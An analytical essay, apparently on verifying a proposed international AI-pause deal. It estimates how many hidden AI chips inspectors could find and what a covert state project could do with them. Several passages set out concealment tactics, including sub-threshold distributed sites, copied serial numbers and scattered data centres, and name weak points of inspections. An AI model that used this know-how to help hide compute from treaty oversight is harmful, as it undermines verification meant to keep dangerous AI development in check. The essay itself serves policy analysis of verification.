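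In the model, concealment technology improves smoothly because companies develop general-purpose AI for profit. It improves quickly at first, then levels off at 120. Detection improves in jumps because governments tend to act after a crisis. For example, the IAEA gained wider inspection powers only after the discovery of Iraq's programme. In the ordinary case, detection gains five points in year three and four points in year seven. With heavy investment, it gains a total of 32 points in three early jumps.

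The gap between the scores determines the chance of detecting a secret attempt:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e<sup>0.4 × gap</sup>)

The chance of detection never falls below 10%, because Allison and Herzog assume that even a very well-hidden project might make a mistake. It is 55% when the two scores are equal, 89% when the searcher is five points ahead, and 21% when the searcher is five points behind, so a modest change in either score can make a large difference.

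The table shows the probability of at least one undetected attempt somewhere in the world within ten years. The last two columns allow for more states being tempted to try once concealment has a clear lead over detection.

| Doubling time for concealment technology | Ordinary detection | Heavy investment | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Heavy investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
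| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Heavy investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk if AI progress is slow, but reduces it much less if progress is fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would gain more by restricting dangerous technology, or by reducing states' desire for a bomb, than by buying better detectors. They also find that when concealment is improving quickly, upgrading detectors two years earlier reduces risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

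The conclusion about the fast case follows largely from the chosen ceilings. Concealment can reach 120 points, while even the heavily funded detectors stop at 82, so the hider must win eventually if progress is fast enough. With a concealment ceiling of 80, the same detectors would regain the lead by year six. Nobody knows the real ceilings, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the question rather than as a forecast.

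The reasons given for expecting fast progress in concealment apply only partly to a covert AI project. AI could replace some of the engineers and researchers who might otherwise talk, and it could produce convincing false paperwork, but it can't remove the need for chips and electricity. Searchers can also use AI to examine satellite images and trade records in bulk. AI may therefore weaken the evidence from people and documents more than the evidence from power and cooling. This would be a particular problem for detecting small sites.

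### Plan A's odds

The most specific estimate for AI comes from "Covert AI Projects", a supplement to Plan A. It first considers how many chips China could hide if it began diverting them a year before a deal. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* puts this at 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, assuming that both governments act competently and the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence" of cheating. The median at the time of the discussion was about 1.5 million H100e. That figure covers the chips initially diverted, without adjusting for the chance that some are found later.

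AI Futures Project then combines a model of hidden sites with a model of AI progress. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the group says the result is about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach "TED-AI" undetected before 2040. TED-AI is the group's name for AI that at least matches top human experts at almost every mental task. The member says the chance is low because a covert project would have trouble staying hidden and would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and because monitoring would make it hard to use the best legal AI systems for secret research.

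This 10% combines the chance of staying hidden with the chance of making enough progress, so it does not mean that detection is 90% likely. If a covert project were certain to make enough progress in time, a 10% chance of success would imply a 90% chance of detection. If it had only a 20% chance of making enough progress, the implied chance of detection would be 50%. The table shows the yearly chance of detection that each combination implies, assuming that the search lasts ten years and the yearly chance stays the same.

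| Chance of enough progress if undetected | Chance of detection over ten years | Chance of detection per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 21% |
| 50% | 80% | 15% |
| 20% | 50% | 7% |

The historical record fits the lower half of this table better than the upper half. A 7% yearly chance of detection would leave a typical programme hidden for about ten years, as in Iraq, while a 21% chance would expose it after about three, as at Fordow. The scenario's hidden project is also meant to be hard to detect. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, *Plan A* places it under a hydroelectric dam, where it would presumably have its own power supply.

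*Additional Research for Plan A* reports that members of the team behind the estimate had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". Outside opinions also vary. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project, but gives no calculation. That figure also applies to a different deal, in which governments have destroyed the factories that make advanced chips and would regard any hidden project as a grave threat.

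A reader on AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might cheat even with poor odds of success, since a deal that slowed the United States would benefit it anyway. This is a reason to assign a higher prior probability to a secret project, but it doesn't change the chance of catching one. If a search that would catch a project 80% of the time finds nothing, a 30% prior falls to 8%, and a 10% prior falls to 2%.

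### Training spread across thousands of small sites

A state could also try to avoid having any large site to find by using distributed training, in which many small groups of chips each process part of the data and exchange results over the internet. MIRI's draft treaty requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100e, so a cheat could set up thousands of groups just below that limit. The treaty forbids connecting them for training, but the owner of a single group could deny that it was part of anything larger.

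MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of how well such a network would work. In response to the results, MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. The new limit matters most for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. About 106 of Nvidia's H20s fit under the old limit, but only 13 under the new one, since each has 96 gigabytes. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites.

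MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network would stay secret, for three reasons. Other governments would have located most chips when the deal began, leaving few for a cheat to collect. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians who set up and repaired them might report it. Inspectors could also visit suspicious or randomly chosen places and look for internet traffic linking one site to the others, although a cheat could disguise that traffic.

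The number of sites is the best argument for this view. If each of 20,000 sites had a 0.01% chance of accidental discovery in a year, the chance of at least one discovery would be 86%. But one discovery would expose the network only if inspectors could trace it to the other sites. Otherwise they would have found only a dozen chips, for which the owner would have an excuse.

The other two arguments are weaker against a powerful state. An early count leaves a cheating state few chips only if it succeeds, and it might miss chips that the state had set aside beforehand. The Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of people quiet for 16 years, even though, as MIRI points out, nobody could guarantee the silence of every technician.

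A government with that much control would probably not choose 20,000 small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e each, and a few of those would need far fewer technicians and wouldn't have to rely on slow internet links. The new memory limit is therefore more useful against companies and criminal groups, which can't hide a large hall on a military base.

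## Checking declarations and working out what share has been found

A state with a secret hall full of chips has to leave the hall out of its declaration or lie about what is in it. Either way, the declaration gives the other side specific statements to test. For declarations of nuclear material, the IAEA distinguishes between correctness, which means that the entries are true, and completeness, which means that nothing is missing. Inspectors can check correctness through routine work at the declared sites. Completeness is much harder to check because it concerns places that are not on the list.

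### Testing a declaration

Suppose China declares 4.7 million H100e, while American analysts estimate 5.0 million from sales, factory output and smuggling. Their estimate has a standard error of 500,000, so the true figure should lie within 500,000 of it about two-thirds of the time. The declaration is only 300,000 lower than the estimate, so the analysts have no good reason to reject it.

A stock estimate is useful mainly for detecting very large under-declarations. To have at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest China, those checking its declaration could object only if it was at least 820,000 H100e below their estimate. Under that rule, they would have a 26% chance of catching China if it had withheld 500,000 H100e, and a 64% chance if it had withheld a million.

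An honest declaration could also fall well short of an outside estimate. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The remotely accessed chips belong in their host countries' declarations, and owners of smuggled chips may not have told Beijing about them. A Chinese declaration that left out both groups might be little more than half of an outside estimate of the compute China uses.

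Comparing the declared serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records is a finer test, because China would have to explain each missing chip. However, Gregory Allen of CSIS, in written testimony to the House science committee, describes smugglers who copied serial numbers to prepare for inspections. Inspectors would therefore want to collect the serial numbers at every site on the same day, to catch duplicates, and to authenticate a sample of chips using the chips' secret keys.

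For Huawei's chips, inspectors would have to compare several sets of Chinese records. SMIC's count of good dies, the packaging plant's use of memory and the buyers' receipts should agree, after allowing for normal failures. If SMIC had made enough good dies for 1.5 million chips and the packaging plant reported only 1.4 million, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 100,000. A government could forge all of these records, but the forgeries would have to agree with each other over several years and with what foreigners already know about Huawei's imports.

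Visits to declared sites are the easiest part. If 5% of the servers listed at a site are missing or fake, inspectors who check 60 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, because 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> is about 0.95. The sample can be about the same size whether the site has 2,000 servers or 20,000. Inspectors would have to check about 300 servers to have the same chance of detecting a problem if only 1% were missing or fake.

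New tools could also show what the declared chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme in the report would install monitoring hardware in data centres. The two sides would also build a data centre that both had verified, where they could run checks without revealing secrets. These tools aren't ready, and David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, expects in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would at least make counting easier, since inspectors could seal each hall and return to it later.

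None of this reveals a site that is missing from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent kinds of check, three based on hardware and three on people. The hardware has to be attached to a chip or built into it, so a person, such as a whistleblower, is more likely to reveal an undeclared site.

### Inspecting places that are not on the list

North Korea's first declaration shows how a check at a declared site can lead to an undeclared one. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. But the chemistry of the inspectors' samples implied several operations in different years. The IAEA then asked to see two places where it suspected North Korea had put the waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had caught a false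 declaration, but they never got a reliable figure for how much plutonium North Korea had made.

Governments may also hesitate to use the inspection rights they have. Since 1997, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state, but none is known to have done so. The treaty also lets an accused state delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country. A delay that long would be a serious weakness in a chip treaty, because chips could be moved in that time and would leave no residue. The IAEA's stronger agreements usually require only 24 hours' notice, but even then inspectors would want to watch the exits while they waited.

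Random visits would make it riskier to hide chips in a building that attracts no suspicion, but they give weak assurance about a whole country. If inspectors visited 300 of 10,000 buildings with a suitable power supply and found no hidden chips, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the buildings had any, which could still mean nearly 100 buildings. Visits based on intelligence should find more per trip, although a decoy can misdirect them.

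### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with differences between the books and the shelves. They treat each plant like a shop at stocktaking. They start with the amount of material at the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a new count. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

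Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero, even at a plant where nothing has been diverted. Plutonium sticks to pipes, ends up in waste and is hard to measure in solution. At a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects MUF to have a standard error of about 1% of the plutonium handled. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, this is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

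In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its Tokai plant was short 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of what the plant had separated. The shortfall had built up over 25 years. Officials then recalculated how much had gone into waste or decayed, and reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. There was no sign that anyone had taken the missing plutonium.

Full access to the records does not solve the problem either. In 1996 the US Department of Energy added up all the plutonium that the United States had produced or acquired over 50 years, a total of 111.4 tonnes. After it subtracted known uses and losses, 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5% of the total, were still missing from the stock.

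Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, and inspectors can count the chips in a hall exactly. If a treaty registered every new chip at the factory, the records for those chips should balance almost perfectly. Most of the uncertainty would come from the opening stock, which is all the chips the country bought, made or smuggled before the treaty began.

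The United Nations did similar accounting in Iraq after the 1991 war, and its success depended on the records. Inspectors knew that the Soviet Union had delivered 819 Scud missiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed some of them, so inspectors dug up the remains, and by 1997 they had accounted for 817. For chemical bombs they had to rely on Iraqi documents that contradicted each other. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported a gap of about 6,500 bombs. He warned the next month that unaccounted-for weapons did not necessarily exist. Supporters of the invasion nevertheless treated such gaps as evidence of a hidden arsenal, which nobody found afterward.

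### The share found, and how far to trust it

The same reasoning applies to chips. Suppose analysts estimate a stock of 5.0 million H100e, with a standard error of 500,000. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have located 4.6 million, with a standard error of 230,000. The located figure is uncertain because some sites don't admit inspectors, so analysts have to estimate the number of chips there from the power supply.

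share found = 4.6 ÷ 5.0 = 92%

unlocated remainder = 5.0 − 4.6 = 0.4 million

Subtracting one uncertain number from another leaves both errors in the answer. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

standard error of the remainder = √(0.5² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.55 million

The error is larger than the remainder. The 90% range for the remainder runs from −0.5 million to 1.3 million H100e. Nobody can locate more chips than exist, so the remainder can't be negative, and anywhere from zero to about 1.3 million H100e could be missing.

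The table gives the probability that the share found meets or exceeds various thresholds. It assumes bell-shaped errors and excludes the impossible cases in which the located chips exceed the stock.

| Share of the stock located | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | Over 99% |
| At least 75% | 97% |
| At least 90% | 45% |
| At least 95% | 20% |
| At least 98.5% | 5% |

We can be confident that most of the chips have been found, but not that nearly all have. Although the central estimate is 92%, the probability that at least 90% have been found is below half because the excluded cases were all at the high end.

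More inspections of known sites would barely help. Even if inspectors counted every located chip perfectly, the standard error of the remainder would fall only from 550,000 to 500,000. Halving the error in the stock estimate instead would reduce it to 340,000. If the true remainder were 75,000 chips, or 1.5% of the stock, analysts would typically need a standard error of about 106,000 to show with 95% confidence that the remainder was below 5% of the stock. That is about a fifth of the 550,000 in the example.

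Public estimates of China's stock are even less precise than the one in the example, mainly because of smuggling. A range of 1.5 to 3.0 million H100e for the end of 2025 implies a standard error of more than 20%, compared with 10% in the example. An intelligence agency could presumably make a more precise estimate, and access to Chinese factories would help a great deal.

Some errors affect both the estimated stock and the count of located chips, so they partly cancel in the share found. If analysts overrate the Ascend 910C, for example, they overstate both figures. They can remove most of this error by comparing physical chips model by model instead of converting everything to H100e.

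Negotiators could easily calculate the share of chips verified from China's declaration instead of its actual stock. If China declares 4.6 million H100e and inspectors confirm all of it, they have verified 100% of the declaration, but that may be only 92% of an actual stock of 5 million. The verified share of the stock can also rise without anyone finding a missing chip. If China added another 5 million H100e under full monitoring, the missing 400,000 would fall from 8% of the stock to 4%.

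### Estimating the sites that two searches missed

Analysts can compare two separate searches to estimate how many sites they have missed, even without knowing the total stock. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They tag the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have tags.

Suppose a satellite survey finds 80 AI data centres, and a search of procurement records finds 60. Of these, 48 are on both lists. The records search therefore found 48 of the 80 satellite sites, or 60%. If it was equally good at finding all the other sites, then its own 60 sites are 60% of the total, and the total is 100:

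estimated total = 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

Together the two searches found 92 different sites (80 + 60 − 48), so they missed about eight. Chance alone gives this estimate a standard error of about four, so the number missed could be anywhere from 1 to 15.

If the 92 sites held the 4.6 million H100e in the earlier example, they would average 50,000 each, and eight more of that size would hold the missing 400,000. Agreement between two such different methods would be encouraging, but there is no reason to expect the missed sites to be of average size. They might be small and so easy to miss, or one might be a large hall that a government had worked hard to hide.

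The method fails when a country deliberately hides sites, because it assumes that a site missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. If the country had another 20 sites that neither search could detect, both lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 100. The analysts would think they had missed eight sites when they had missed 28.

The estimate is also too low if hidden sites are merely hard to find. Suppose there are 100 ordinary sites and 50 hidden ones. One search finds 80% of the ordinary sites, the other finds 60%, and each finds 10% of the hidden ones. On average the searches would find 85 and 65 sites, with 48 or 49 in common. The formula would give a total of about 114 sites, which implies that the searches missed about 12, when they would actually have missed about 48.

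Shared leads cause the same problem. If the satellite analysts had looked at the procurement list before choosing where to search, the lists would overlap more and the estimated total would fall. The formula can also exaggerate the number of missing sites if the trade records mostly reveal Nvidia chips and the satellites mostly reveal Ascends, because the two lists might then overlap very little.

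With three or more lists, statisticians can partly measure how the lists depend on each other, but the estimate still depends on the model they choose. Peru's truth commission used three lists to estimate that about 69,000 people had died or disappeared in the country's internal conflict, nearly three times as many as appeared on the lists. An economist who reanalysed the data in 2019 got about 48,000. A government could test its search methods more directly by having one agency disguise sites at home and another try to find them.

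### Where the 98.5% figure comes from

Plan A's supporters give a much higher figure than 92%. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a deal could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The post later applies the figure to China and concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites open to American auditors.

Inspectors could find nearly all of the world's chips and still miss a large share of China's. Suppose China held 5% of the world's chips, roughly its companies' recent share. If inspectors found every chip elsewhere but only 70% of China's, they would have found 98.5% of the world's chips.

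AI Futures Project's numbers fit the worldwide reading better. Its supplement "Covert AI Projects" gives a range for diverted chips with an upper end of 1.4% of the world's AI compute, which leaves 98.6%, almost the same figure. Because it is an 80% range, there would be about a 10% chance that China had hidden more. This would also explain why Astral Codex Ten writes "at least".

A member of AI Futures Project says the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 in the scenario. If China still held 5% of that, it would have 10 million. The group's median of 1.5 million hidden H100e would be 15% of China's chips, leaving 85% for inspectors to find. At the upper end of the range, China would have hidden 28%. The 1.5 million would be only 1.5% of China's stock if China had 100 million H100e, or half the world's total.

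China's share could change by 2029, and in one branch of the scenario the covert project is smaller, with about 500,000 H100e. That would still be 5% of a stock of 10 million. On these numbers, the claim that the United States could locate 98.5% of China's own chips looks much too strong.

The percentage applies to the start of the deal in 2029. It apparently rests on the same assumptions as the group's range for diverted chips, including that China has only a year to prepare. With more time, China might hide more. The estimate also covers only chips that China diverts on purpose. Scrapped chips, clerical errors and smuggled chips whose owners do not report them would add to the share that has not been located.

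Plan A also assumes a great deal of cooperation. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would all have to register and submit to inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's defence of the regulations. China would have to allow all this even if it were running a secret project, so the figure cannot be used to estimate what the United States could find alone.

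Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons for expecting such a high share. Most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators can trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both arguments are stronger for American chips than for Chinese ones. Many Chinese AI data centres are small, and legal imports, which have the best sales records, make up only about a sixth of China's stock. Huawei's customer records could cover much of the rest, but American auditors would have to decide whether to believe them.

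The post gives no margin of error and doesn't make clear whether the 98.5% refers to physical chips or to computing performance. It also doesn't specify how much of that share would come from data centres that are easy to see and how much from sales records. The last point matters most for China, because a state that wanted to cheat could influence its own companies' records much more easily than hide a gigawatt data centre.

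### South African uranium and Soviet warheads

Two earlier attempts to count a state's nuclear holdings show how much access matters. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that October. It had secretly built and dismantled six atomic bombs, but President F. W. de Klerk did not admit this until March 1993. Inspectors therefore had to check an enrichment plant's past output without at first knowing what much of its uranium had been used for.

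Inspectors compared the uranium that had gone into South Africa's enrichment plant with the product and waste that had come out, and the amounts did not appear to match. South Africa let them study the plant's operating records, question its staff and visit military sites. They used the records to recalculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the result was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

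"Consistent" meant within the margin of error. The IAEA had already warned that showing such a list to be complete was inherently difficult when a country had run a large nuclear programme for many years. It was 2010 before the agency drew the broader conclusion that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

The United States had no such access to Soviet warheads. It could count missile silos, bombers and submarines by satellite well enough for arms control treaties, but warheads are small and the Soviet Union kept many of them in closed storage. In 1992 a CIA official told Congress that the former Soviet arsenal contained about 30,000 warheads, give or take 5,000.

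The next year Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said that the arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. If Mikhailov was right, they had accounted for 73% of the warheads. Nobody checked his statement against Russian records, and later independent estimates put the peak closer to 40,000, which would raise the share to just over 80%. Mikhailov also said that the Soviet Union had produced more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, over twice what many in the West had thought.

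An AI deal would probably fall between these cases. Chips in use are easier to detect than stored warheads because they need power and cooling, and many of China's chips were once in foreign hands. But China would still be making chips and might be hiding some, whereas South Africa had given up its bombs, closed the plant and wanted the world to believe it.

Inspectors in Iraq did better than 98.5%, accounting for 99.8% of the country's Scud missiles, but they knew how many had been delivered, had the right to dig for wreckage, and had six years to search a country that had just lost a war. Nvidia could similarly list the chips it sold legally to China, but inspectors would need China to supply the list of Ascend chips.

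## What the unlocated chips could be used for

Even a good count leaves some chips unlocated, and their importance depends on what a state could do with them. In one branch of AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, or about 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the time.

### From hidden chips to training runs

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, which is half its 8-bit rate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that speed in practice. In a year, or 31.5 million seconds, the project's chips would perform:

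500,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations

They would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 83 minutes.

AI companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, so any comparison with real models is rough. Outside estimates suggest that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the hidden chips could do in 29 days. The largest runs have probably grown since then. In *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, a fictional company trains a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations and builds data centres for one with 10<sup>28</sup>, about a thousand times as many as GPT-4 used. The hidden chips would need 58 days to train the first model and 19 months to train the second.

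The covert project would be smaller than at least five existing data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100e and that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 1.02 million. Three more American sites have over 600,000 each. Colossus 2 could do a full year of the covert project's work in less than six months.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other amounts. The two smallest are the ends of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out for a well-hidden site. The two largest are AI Futures Project's median estimate of how many chips China could divert and the top of its 80% range.

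| Hidden chips (H100e) | Share of 200 million | Operations per year | Time to perform 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 58 days |
| 1,500,000 | 0.75% | 1.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 19 days |
| 2,800,000 | 1.4% | 3.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 10 days |

These times are for a single run that works the first time. Developers also need compute for experiments to work out how to set up the run, so a real project would take longer.

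### Running copies of an existing model

A state that already has a capable model could use its hidden chips to run that model instead of training a new one. The number of copies it could run depends on the model's size. Suppose the model needs 2 trillion operations per token (a word or part of a word). Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so assume that each chip reaches only 10% of its 16-bit speed. Each chip would then produce 50 tokens a second, far faster than a person can type. At one copy per chip, 500,000 H100e could run half a million copies continuously.

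Those copies could write software, look for weaknesses in foreign computer networks or help design weapons. They would need no large training run, so a limit on training would not stop them. Because H20s have fast memory, a hidden stock of them could support more copies than one would expect from its H100e figure.

Copies that did AI research would have to share the chips with their own experiments. If the project used half of its chips to run 250,000 automated researchers, the other half would give each researcher one H100e for testing ideas. A leading company with 30 times as many chips could give each of the same number of researchers far more computing power for experiments, which is one reason a large number of copies does not guarantee fast progress.

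A commenter under *Additional Research for Plan A* compares the hidden chips to human brains. If a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, as the commenter assumes, the median of 1.5 million hidden H100e could run at least 1.5 million simulated brains. Nobody has software that could do this, and estimates of the brain's computing speed differ enormously. But the comparison suggests that hardware would not be the main obstacle if someone found much better algorithms.

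### Distance, failures and stolen models

A state might scatter its chips to hide them. Half a million H100s would fill 100 of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart describe. They think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts across many sites for a training run, though not easily. If scattering made training take 30% longer, the project's yearly output would fall from 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations to about 4.8 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Scattering would slow the running of copies of a model much less, because copies at different sites can work on separate tasks.

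Chip failures would reduce the project's computing capacity gradually. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the training about 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% would have failed each year. Technicians can repair or restart some faulty chips, so the permanent loss was probably lower. At 9% a year and with no replacements, 500,000 chips would become about 312,000 after five years and 195,000 after ten. The project would still do about 80% as much work in the first five years as it would have done without failures.

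A stolen model would spare the project both the final training run and the research behind it. AI research would be public under Plan A, but the trained models would stay in guarded data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the network links would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. A spy could also learn from a model without copying it, through distillation, which means collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. AI Futures Project lists theft and distillation among the questions that need more research, and says its plan partly depends on governments eventually agreeing about whether they can prevent theft.

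Secrecy may also make training harder. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses the objection that developers may need to observe many customers using a powerful model in order to train it. A covert project has no customers, though it might copy data from a legal Chinese company that has them.

Better algorithms could outweigh all of these losses. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, close to some past estimates for language models, then after three years the same chips could do the work of 27 times as many today. If 9% of the chips failed each year, the gain would still be about twentyfold. An improvement of just 10% a year would make up for the failures.

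### Why Plan A expects the project to take more than a decade

AI Futures Project worries most about superintelligence, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) defines as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects it to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further.

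In the scenario, an unrestrained race would produce superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the deal takes full effect. One reader understood the covert-project branch to mean that the hidden project would not reach superintelligence until around 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do one year of work. A member of the group replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little.

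The group's rule for converting compute into speed makes this easier to check. AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the compute would go 6 times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. For a covert project with a thirtieth of the leading companies' earlier compute, the group's figure in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the slowdown would be:

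6<sup>log₁₀ 30</sup> ≈ 14

One year of work would therefore take about 14 years, which fits the 2044 date. The group's own model is more detailed than this calculation. Its rule is also uncertain, and at the ends of the 80% range, the same work would take 6 or 22 years.

The answer also depends heavily on how many chips the project has. A leading company had 15 million H100e if the thirtyfold gap is measured from the 500,000 in the branch, or 45 million if it is measured from the median of 1.5 million. The table shows how long one year of the leading company's work would take in each case.

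| Hidden chips (H100e) | Leading company had 15 million | Leading company had 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14 years | 33 years |
| 1,500,000 | 6 years | 14 years |
| 3,000,000 | 3.5 years | 8 years |

Astral Codex Ten says a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade". If the world has 200 million H100e, that project would have 3 million, and by the group's rule it would take 3.5 to 8 years. The claim therefore looks too confident for a project of that size, though it is more plausible for one with 500,000 H100e.

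The group's long timeline also depends on the assumptions that the covert project cannot obtain many more chips, that it cannot use the best legal AI systems for its research without the deal's monitors noticing, and that nobody finds a drastically better design that works with little compute.

The deal also has to start early enough. A member of the group writes in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* that covert projects are "much more worrying" if the deal begins after AI has fully automated coding. In the scenario, the deal begins in 2029, a year before that point. But the group's forecasts have since changed, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best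 human researchers working without AI.

If they are right, a deal in 2029 would be about two years too late for the covert-project estimate to apply. If a leading company were only three months from superintelligence when the deal began, the hidden project, with the company's latest software and a fourteenfold slowdown, would need 3.5 years to finish the same work.

### Whether published research would close the gap

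Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, so a covert project could read about nearly every new algorithm. The reader who questioned the date of 2044 thought this would leave the project with only the "last mile" to complete. Another reader asked what would stop the project from using methods the deal had banned, and the only obstacle would be its own limits.

The group accepts that algorithms will leak to covert projects. This is one of its main reasons for improving legal AI mostly by adding chips, since a covert project couldn't copy a data centre as it could an algorithm. The plan would also steer companies towards advances that are hard to reuse elsewhere, such as huge collections of training exercises, software built for particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale.

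How well this works depends on how fast the leaked algorithms improve. The table shows how long those improvements would take to make up for the project having a thirtieth of a leading company's compute, if 9% of the hidden chips fail each year. By then, the project could do as much as the company could at the start of the deal.

| Yearly improvement from leaked algorithms | Time to make up a thirtyfold gap |
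|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.4 years |
| 2 times | 5.7 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years |
| 1.3 times | 20 years |

A wait of a decade or more is plausible only if the useful improvement is about 1.5 times a year or less, well below the threefold rate. This could happen if most progress needs large amounts of compute, and one commenter puts that share at around 90%. If the hidden project could use only a tenth of a threefold improvement (measured on a logarithmic scale), it would gain about 12% a year, barely enough to offset its failed chips. But the commenter doesn't explain the 90%, and AI Futures Project says uncertainty about the current rate of software progress is the main reason its own compute estimate is so uncertain.

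Some readers fear a discovery that would make compute much less important. One thinks researchers who are free to publish will probably find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A state would then need no hidden data centre. A reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that such sudden improvements have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. Its writer would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort on the search under Plan A.

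Breakthroughs in AI efficiency may be more likely under Plan A than they have been in the past. Astral Codex Ten describes billions of AI systems, at the level of top human experts, working on how to make AI safe. The deal would restrict their work on making AI more capable, but safety research and capabilities research overlap. Breakthroughs have been rare so far, but that is weaker evidence about a world with that many new researchers, even if most of them never look for a more efficient design.

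### Forethought's warning about a one-week explosion

A different objection concerns the chips that everyone knows about. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the compute that would accumulate under Plan A to flammable material. (Forethought is a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI.) The plan holds back software from about 2030, but the world's total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster:

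2033: 5² = 25 times faster

2040: 5⁴ = 625 times faster

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Companies would also have published many algorithms that the deal barred them from using, and anyone who broke the deal could adopt them all at once. Davidson therefore warns that a single project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week.

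This argument applies to a government or company that secretly misuses a large declared data centre, but not to 500,000 hidden chips on their own. If a leading company with 15 million H100e needed a year, then by Davidson's rule a project would need about 4.3 billion H100e to finish in a week, more than 8,000 times as many as the covert project has. Better algorithms could in theory make up the difference, but even if their efficiency tripled every year, this would take at least eight years.

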